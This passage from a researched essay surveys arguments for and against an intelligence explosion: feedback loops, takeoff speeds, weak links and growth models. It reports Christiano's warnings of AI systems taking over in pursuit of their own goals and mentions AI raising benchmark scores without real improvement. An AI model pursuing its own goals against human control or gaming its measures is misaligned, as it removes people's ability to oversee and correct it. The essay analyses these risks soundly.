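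This reply makes it unlikely that the gains from sharing knowledge are over, but the figure of 1% is a guess. The inference from evolution to engineering is even less certain, partly for reasons Yudkowsky gives himself. He calls his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". He thinks selection pressure for intelligence was probably rising during the period, which could hide diminishing returns. He also accepts that the difficulty of improving a mind almost certainly differs for evolution, human engineers and an AI.

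The evolutionary evidence is therefore reasonably good against a fizzle below the human level but has little direct bearing on what happens above it. For that, Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence became sharply harder to improve just past the point evolution happened to reach, particularly as the human mind is poorly designed in many ways. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Chalmers makes a similar point about evolution and upper limits. Both arguments are persuasive that intelligence can exceed the human level, but neither shows how fast it could improve beyond that point.

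### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combines the growing push and the growing difficulty in one formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the effort each gain requires. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom expects a "crossover", after which most of it comes from the system itself and each improvement increases optimisation power.

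Suppose the effort doubles whenever the system's intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance stays the same, each doubling takes as long as the one before, which is ordinary exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, the two cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year, with no explosion.

The formula's weakness is that it is close to a definition. Nobody has a unit for recalcitrance, so almost any history of AI would fit it. Bostrom answers by giving reasons why recalcitrance might be low at the critical moment. A single missing insight might be all that holds a system back. Once the system could understand what it read, it might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. Many chips might already exist for it to run on.

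Those were sensible possibilities in 2014, but AI companies have since made some of these gains themselves. Language models were trained on much of the internet long before any of them could do serious research, and the companies now buy as many chips as they can get. A system that reached the crossover today would therefore have fewer easy gains left. It could still improve its own algorithms, and the most developed recent argument concerns those improvements.

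### The software loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. They start from AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which is a much narrower requirement than Good's. In the passage that Cunningham quotes, they define a software intelligence explosion as a scenario in which AI becomes dramatically more capable "just by finding software improvements", while the stock of chips stays the same.

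The loop works as follows, with invented numbers for a company that employs 1,000 researchers:

1. The company trains an AI that can do the work of any of them.
2. Training took an enormous number of chips, and the same chips can now run 100,000 copies of the AI at once.
3. The copies look for better algorithms, training methods and data.
4. They find a way to halve the computing power that each copy needs. The same chips can now run 200,000 copies, or a smaller number of more capable ones.
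5. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

The next halving will probably be harder to find, but the workforce has doubled. If the search takes less than twice as much effort as the last one, it will finish sooner, and progress will speed up for as long as that remains true. If it takes more than twice the effort, each round will be slower than the last, although the company may still be moving far faster than it did with 1,000 people. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly software had improved in several areas of computing and how much research effort that had taken. They judged that the gains had probably been large enough to keep the loop accelerating.

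This improves on Good's argument by replacing "even better machines" with measurable quantities. It also deals with part of the scarcity problem, since the loop needs no new chips. But the existing chips have to run both the copies and the experiments that test the copies' ideas. A hundred times as many researchers with the same equipment would not make a hundred times as many discoveries. Training a new model can also take months, however quickly the AI thinks.

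Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training. If an improvement halves what a training run needs, the company can do twice as many runs on the same chips, or finish each one sooner. This helps a lot if small experiments reliably predict results for large systems, but much less if the benefits of some ideas appear only at full size. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) write that experts disagree wildly about whether something will block the loop, with scarce computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms as the main candidates.

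### Three loops and their delays

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The loops differ mainly in what has to happen between one round of improvement and the next.

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Testing the change and often training a new model |
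| Chip design | The computing power of each chip | Manufacturing the new chips and installing them |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories, machinery and power supplies |

Davidson and his colleagues expect the software loop to be the fastest because it requires no manufacturing. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Software corresponds to the prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile and chips to the delayed ones. Yudkowsky likewise used "prompt" for an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for new factories.

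He also gives an example of how much the waiting matters. If the owner can keep reinvesting the gains, an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour multiplies the original sum about 6,300 times in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. An AI that could choose would therefore usually work on its own code before working on factories.

The slower loops still matter to the case. If better algorithms became hard to find, AI that had already improved greatly could turn to designing chips and running factories, and growth might pick up again after a pause. The chip production loop is the hardest to automate fully because it needs robots, mines and building sites as well as researchers.

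### How fast, and how far

David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the argument, splits it into three parts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Some quantity has to grow, its growth has to accelerate, and the acceleration has to cause a break in human history. Supporters of the argument agree that growth would accelerate, but they measure different quantities and expect breaks of very different sizes.

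| Author | How fast | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No timescale in the 1965 argument | Human intelligence left far behind |
| Chalmers | Decades at most from AI+ to AI++, and perhaps only years | As far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse |
| Yudkowsky | Anything from seconds to years once the gains sustain themselves | More powerful than the rest of the world economy |
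| Bostrom | A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years | Radical superintelligence |
| Eth and Davidson | Months | Dramatically more capable AI on the same chips |

Accounts of the fastest explosions depend on steps that are hard to check. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that has run out of easy improvements might predict how proteins fold, order custom proteins by post and use them to build microscopic factories, which would then make much faster processors. Protein folding was only an example, but it turned out to be a poor sign of general ability. AlphaFold, a specialised DeepMind program that could not redesign itself or anything else, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020.

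Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but not better. In a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Yudkowsky later marked the page obsolete. Chalmers thinks the reasoning still suggests that speed could approach its physical limits, which he assumes are far above the brain's speed.

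Davidson and Tom Houlden give the most specific estimate, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They put the chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, counting gains from both software and chips. Three years' worth in one would be an enormous change for governments and employers to absorb, but it would fall far short of Chalmers's gap between a person and a mouse, and even further short of a takeoff completed within days.

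Those percentages are also less reliable than they look. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that half of the inputs to one central estimate were guesses by five AI lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

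## The case for a gradual speed-up

Some people expect AI to speed up its own development enormously but think "explosion" misdescribes how this will happen. They expect AI to spread through research and the wider economy over several years, each more disruptive than the last, with no single machine or moment setting it off. Their main reason is that weaker versions of a technology usually come first. An AI that can do half of a researcher's job should arrive before one that can do all of it, and companies will use it as soon as it is profitable. By the time anyone builds a machine like the one Good described, slightly less capable ones should already have changed the world a great deal.

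Robin Hanson defended a version of this view in 2008, though he expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano later succeeded him as a defender of gradualism. Christiano is an AI researcher who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers.

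### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Cunningham quotes, Christiano distinguished a breakthrough within a small group from a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the broader economy. To tell them apart, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

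"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's takeoff. In its first stage, output doubles in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year. Hanson put the normal doubling time at about 15 years. The economist William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, so even this first stage would nearly qualify. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and would have called Christiano's version moderate.

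A fast takeoff, as the test defines it, would break a very old pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of world output for any doubling in *n* years that had no doubling in 4*n* years before it. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Figures for output that long ago are very rough, but a fast takeoff would still be the first such doubling in about five thousand years.

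Whether AI would break the pattern depends on how fast its output grows. A commenter on LessWrong considered a simple case where AI can replace people at any task, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total rose from roughly 1 unit to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes that increase a full doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

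If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Growth over the previous four years would have looked almost normal, so the takeoff would count as fast.

The commenter was replying to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post that raises a problem with using world output at all. AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and then show up in the output figures all at once. The takeoff would then count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the technology had developed gradually. Yudkowsky went further in a debate about the test, where he thought it most likely that the economy would grow at an ordinary rate until AI suddenly killed everybody.

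### Christiano in 2026

Christiano no longer sounds much like a gradualist. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip".

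In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover within the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if developers do not slow down. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

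In the same interview, Christiano spoke of a possible "rapid intelligence explosion". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development, and that there is very little chance of a transition that looks smooth. World output has not recently doubled within a four-year period, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and the economy soon began to double annually, the takeoff would count as fast by his own test.

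It is harder to say how far Christiano has changed his mind about the process. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's account is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016. The 2018 test does not cover when takeoff will begin or whether people will keep control, so someone could expect AI to improve in many small steps and still think this will start next year and end very badly.

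### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones expects a gradual change for a different reason. He thinks the tasks AI cannot yet do, which he calls "weak links", will hold back total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to a summary of his work, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that its effect on economic growth will be modest for a decade or two.

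Suppose a project takes ten hours of work, and AI makes nine of those hours instantaneous but leaves the last one unchanged. The project now takes one hour, so it goes ten times faster. A much cleverer AI would make no further difference unless it could help with the remaining hour. If AI could instantly do 99% of the work, the project would go a hundred times faster, and the speed-up would be unlimited only if AI could do all of it.

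Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a formula for output *Y*, given the amount *Yᵢ* that the economy produces of each task:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the model, σ is set below 1, so every task is essential. Even if output of every task but one were infinite, total output would be no higher than the output of that remaining task.

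When σ is 0.5, making nine of ten equal tasks infinite raises output tenfold, the same answer as in the ten-hour project. But the answer is very sensitive to σ. At 0.25 the same automation slightly more than doubles output, and at 0.8 it raises output ten-thousand-fold. Two people who agree that weak links exist could therefore still expect very different futures. Jones and Tonetti argue for a value well below 1, and they cite an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, how easily machinery and other capital can replace labour.

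They also calculate from historical data that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the same pace, about 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth therefore came from giving machines more tasks, and improving machines at the same tasks would have brought fairly little alone.

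This supports the weak-links view, although one input is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, which they call their "heroic measurement".

In their model of the future, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, much like the loop in the case for an explosion. But if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, though only once the last weak links are gone.

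The paper's dates are much less certain than its reasoning. The March 2026 version includes a warning that its numbers may change. That same month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited an earlier version in which a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

### Research is only part of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a related claim in the title of a 2025 essay, *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*. Weak links are one reason to think they are right. If AI made drug discovery a thousand times faster, patients would not get new drugs a thousand times faster, because companies would still have to test the drugs on patients, build factories and persuade doctors to prescribe them. AI that helped a little with every stage might do more for patients.

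Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about economic value, an intelligence explosion is still possible. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and a company could in principle automate it and build a superintelligence before most other jobs had changed. A separate disagreement is whether better algorithms can sustain runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario Erdil and Barnett call a "software-only singularity".

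Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave such a runaway a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still treats the idea as a serious possibility, since a 10% chance of superintelligence within three years would be reason enough for governments to prepare.

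### Several thresholds instead of one

Ajeya Cotra's milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy make it possible to describe automation without naming a single day on which AI takes over. Each milestone depends on how much work would still get done if either the people or the AIs suddenly left. The table gives invented figures for an AI laboratory, with its normal output at each stage set to 100:

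| Stage | Output without the people | Output without the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

Before adequacy, AI may already be very useful, but work would stop without people. Cotra compares this to modern farming, which would produce far less without tractors but nothing without farmers. At parity, people still contribute a great deal. At supremacy, they only hinder the work, as they already do when they play alongside a chess computer.

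Cotra applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, making six in all. Production includes the chip factories, power plants and mines that AI depends on. AI could reach supremacy in research while still needing people to keep its power plants running.

The milestones could still be close together. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research was close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years after that. She expected supremacy within another year, because by then millions of AIs would be doing the research instead of thousands of humans. On her timeline, people might have very little time to adjust between the later milestones.

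### Automating the weak links

People who expect an explosion usually accept that weak links exist, but argue that AI will soon automate those links too. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. Much of the gap arises because the blogger expects automation to happen earlier.

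Current models have weaknesses of their own, such as needing far more data than people do to learn a new skill. Kokotajlo similarly expects these to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has fully automated AI research. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel explains how skill at AI research could turn into general ability. AI research has measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods also tend to be useful for more than their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Patel therefore expects AI that is good at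 AI research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, a critic he quotes, objects that choosing the right measure is most of the work. A system can raise its score without becoming more useful, and somebody has to notice and design a better test. If people still have to do that, it is the kind of weak link Jones describes. Patel's examples are good evidence that research advances can spread to many mental tasks, but a better learning method does not by itself build factories, so they are weaker evidence about physical work.

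A gradual process could also be too fast for anyone to control. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In the ten-hour example, automating 20% of the work makes the project only 1.25 times faster, so a government that waited for a large effect before acting might have much less than three years left.

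Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that recursive self-improvement will not begin at a single moment, and expects people to lose control gradually if they lose it at all. He argues that there could still be a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference, and that people might recognise it only after passing it.

Weak links may even make some dangers arrive sooner. Jones points out that when every link is essential, damaging one can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it was still too limited to raise economic growth much.

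## The case that gains will fade

Gradualists expect AI to keep speeding up its own development, but only as fast as the slowest parts of the work allow. Other sceptics expect the gains to fade. They often conflate three claims: that AI does not meaningfully improve AI, that it does but each round yields less than the last, and that it does but only in fields where a computer can check the answers. If a laboratory's AI doubled the pace of its research, the first claim would be false, but later gains could still shrink or never spread beyond mathematics and code.

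### A brain in a jar

François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software library, published "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it point by point the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

Chollet argued that a mind is only one part of a larger system, along with a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output. If brains were what limited us, he argued, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Any superhuman AI would be the work of a whole civilisation, so he concluded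 that it could not build a better AI by itself, just as no individual human can.

Yudkowsky replied that people are a poor sample, because all human brains share one design and are about the same size. He noted that people reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had recently taught itself the board game Go from scratch and, in three days, surpassed everything human players had learned from one another.

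Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He took this to mean that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant. Across all possible sequences of coin tosses, a thousand heads in a row are followed by tails as often as by heads. In the real world, such a run usually has a cause and continues, so a method that detects patterns does better than guessing, and some methods detect more patterns than others. A simple statistical rule can learn that a coin lands heads 73% of the time, but it would miss strict alternation between heads and tails, which a person would soon spot. Yudkowsky concluded that generality is a matter of degree, and that humans have enough of it to have walked on the Moon.

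AlphaGo Zero works better as an answer to Chollet than as evidence for an explosion. Go has a few fixed rules, and a program can play itself any number of times with a clear winner each time. AI research, by contrast, requires experiments, which take chips and time. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold without speeding up the outside world, and guessed that progress might go only fifty times faster, which would mean losing 95% of the extra speed to the researchers' slower surroundings. Chollet was right that surroundings matter a great deal, but a fiftyfold speed-up would still be enormous.

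Parts of his essay are now out of date. In 2017 he could fairly call AI systems "hyper specialized", citing Go and image labelling, but today's leading models write, program and prove theorems. He also asserted that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Anthropic now reports that delegating AI development to AI is speeding up its work, which would be hard to explain if he were right. This is strong evidence against the claim that no self-improvement loop exists. It doesn't settle whether an AI can build a better one by itself, because people at the company still direct the work.

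### More effort for the same progress

Chollet had a stronger argument about science, which he considered possibly the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. Discoveries give scientists better tools for making further discoveries, yet he thought progress had been roughly linear. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, while researchers had to train for longer and specialise more narrowly. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new person to learn everything from the beginning, whereas an AI could copy what another one knows.

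Copying would shorten the training, but it would not make the remaining discoveries easier. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and even a better angler is left with the harder ones. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a pattern called Moore's law, but by the end this took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the same tendency in research on intelligence the "complexity brake", and Lambert relies on this idea in his Interconnects essay.

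Thorstad uses the figures on chips to criticize one of Bostrom's models, in which a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and then becomes infinite. The model assumes that improvements get easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom based this assumption on machine capacity having doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort had not been constant.

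The same figures also suggest a reply to Thorstad. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly two-million-fold. If the researchers had been AIs running on those chips, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research effort, that effort would also have grown two-million-fold, when the industry needed only an eighteen-fold increase. Recursive self-improvement can continue even as good ideas get much harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

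In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by Forethought, Eth and Davidson base their case that software gains could keep accelerating on the same comparison. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers, and AI companies were also buying far more chips for experiments. If those chips produced much of the progress, the gains would be smaller in a self-improvement loop where the number of chips stays fixed.

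Thorstad would also deny that twice the computing power means twice the research. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He points out that if intelligence had risen in step with transistor counts, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. According to a blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, it is very plausible that designing machines is like chess in this respect. In the post's example, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

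For chess and Go, much of this pattern comes from the rating scale. A 400-point lead on the usual scale means odds of about ten to one, so a player who gains 400 points every few years multiplies those odds by ten each time. This progress could be called either linear or exponential. Self-improvement depends on how much better the machine gets at AI research, which chess ratings don't measure. An AI company can also use extra computing power to run more copies of a model instead of one cleverer model.

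### Who has to prove what

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes what proponents of an explosion expect to happen next, so the impressive AI of 2026 does little to answer him. An explosion in Chalmers's sense requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. Thorstad calls the claim that this will happen extraordinary and says its defenders should give "many excellent reasons" to believe it.

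Thorstad's best illustration is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model implied that, if the pattern continued, population would become infinite by 2026. Growth did accelerate for a time, but demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad thinks Chalmers made a similar mistake by citing Turing, who worked when computing was new and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries.

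In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author reply to recent philosophical critics. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad is impatient with this kind of move. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he discusses why people keep retreating to weaker versions when challenged.

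Retreating to a weaker claim is reasonable if that claim is true, but the old argument for catastrophe relied on speed, so anyone who gives up the speed needs a new argument. Thorstad notes that slower growth gives governments and rival developers more time to react and makes it less likely that a single AI will dominate everyone else. Davidson and Houlden's central scenario, in which three years of progress happen in one, would leave governments very little time, but it is much slower than a takeoff over a weekend.

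### Naam's estimate

Thorstad's evidence mostly predates today's AI models. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam updated the argument in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

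On the simplest reading, each gain now leads to a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large. If AI research produced an improvement of 10 points on some scale, that would lead to another 1 or 2 points, then a fraction of a point, and the total would never pass 12.5.

The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's case in four arguments. OpenAI's data show that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress will require exponentially more chips and money. Finally, the rate of AI progress shows no sign of rising.

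Later evidence counts against the last of these. In November METR published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on AI's contribution to the company's research. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR was confident that faster growth in training chips had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this properly, because the report uses the company's own measure of capability and Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR found most useful. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has accelerated.

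Garicano and Imas also found that each unit of progress has become more expensive, as Naam's other arguments suggest. Both findings can be true. Suppose a company improves its models by 10 points a year for $1 billion, and later by 20 points a year for $4 billion. Its annual progress has doubled, but each point now costs $200 million instead of $100 million. The 2026 results therefore weaken one of Naam's arguments for shrinking gains but don't refute the claim itself.

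Even the growing amount of resources needed for each "unit of progress" is hard to interpret, because such a unit has no natural size. If gaining one more point on an index makes an AI three times as useful for research, that more than makes up for the point taking twice the resources of the one before. Any estimate of the loop's strength, including Naam's, depends on the scale chosen for capability, and the right scale here would measure the ability to improve AI.

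Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns against treating evidence for one step toward an explosion as evidence for the next. The steps are handing a task to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an explosion. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all of the code. Narayanan says those companies release their work only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential.

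Naam's estimate also applies only to the loop as it works today. Patel, whom Smith contrasts with him, argues that AI research could change as abruptly as mathematics did. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. At that pace, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times might not last long. Naam admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everybody needs better data.

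### Only what a computer can grade

Gains in mathematics may also be a poor guide to self-improvement, because a computer can check a proof. Salvaggio attributes much of AI's recent improvement in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio doesn't dismiss the resulting abilities, but he argues that they needn't bring others that self-improvement requires, such as choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising a dead end. He cites a study in which AI agents given research questions did badly at all three.

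Narayanan's own research on AI agents also found weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he thinks AI might overcome them soon and deliberately doesn't base his argument on them. That seems wise, because many recent predictions about what AI could not do have failed.

The mathematical results of 2026 show that training can make AI better than the best people at tasks whose answers can be checked, but they are much weaker evidence about other tasks. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

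Patel replies that AI research is itself largely checkable, and that better learning methods carry over to other fields. He also offers evidence that improving training data may not require experts in every subject. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. More of the progress came from the data than from the designs, and the data had improved mainly because researchers had become better at filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine learning specialists can do that work without knowing medicine or law, so perhaps an AI that was good only at machine learning could too.

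This weakens the claim that the need for checkable answers limits gains, at least in AI research, but public datasets can't show how much AI companies benefit from the experts they pay. Wu's objection that choosing the right measure is most of the work still applies.

Salvaggio also expects AI agents, which usually run as many copies of the same model, to converge on the same ideas when nobody redirects them. Narayanan sees a similar danger for science as a whole if everyone relies on the same few models, although he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

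In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson's co-author defended the value of copies using the example of Ava, a talented researcher. A company that hires more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain and develop new ideas. A critic agreed that the first few copies would add about as much as Ava herself. But the critic thought that science depends on fierce disagreement, and that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

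Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains an example that fits both sides. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky blamed the crowd's defeat on the slowness of human speech, which AI agents could avoid. But the game also suggests that one better player can be worth more than thousands of extra ones. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) raises a similar doubt about large groups of agents. If 100,000 copies of an AI have only as many different ideas as a few hundred people, Eth and Davidson's software loop would start with the equivalent of far fewer than 100,000 researchers.

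## The mathematics of explosive growth

Economists usually describe the self-improvement loop with one equation. It turns the dispute over whether gains fade or run away into a dispute about a single number, r:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and r sets how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

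Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so that capability is growing by 50% a year at the start whatever r is:

| Time | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The doubling times explain the last column. When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 1.4 years. When r is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 1.7 years and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. When r is 1.5, the first takes about 1.2 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into four years, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never adds up to more than 1. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve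 the term "intelligence explosion" for it.

When r is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but the AI still gains more capability each year than it did the year before. For example, when r is 0.5, a growth rate of 50% falls to about 29% after three years. The yearly gains shrink only if r is below zero.

An r above 1 may also make little difference for a long time. With the same starting values, the singularity comes after 20 years if r is 1.1 and after 200 years if r is 1.01.

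Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use the equation expect it to stop fitting before the singularity, much as exponential growth stops fitting a population that runs out of room. The equation could still be the best simple description of a long stretch of progress before that.

### Where r comes from

The usual way to work out r starts with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before his work on weak links. It describes technology in general:

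dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

The first parameter, λ, accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time, since a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

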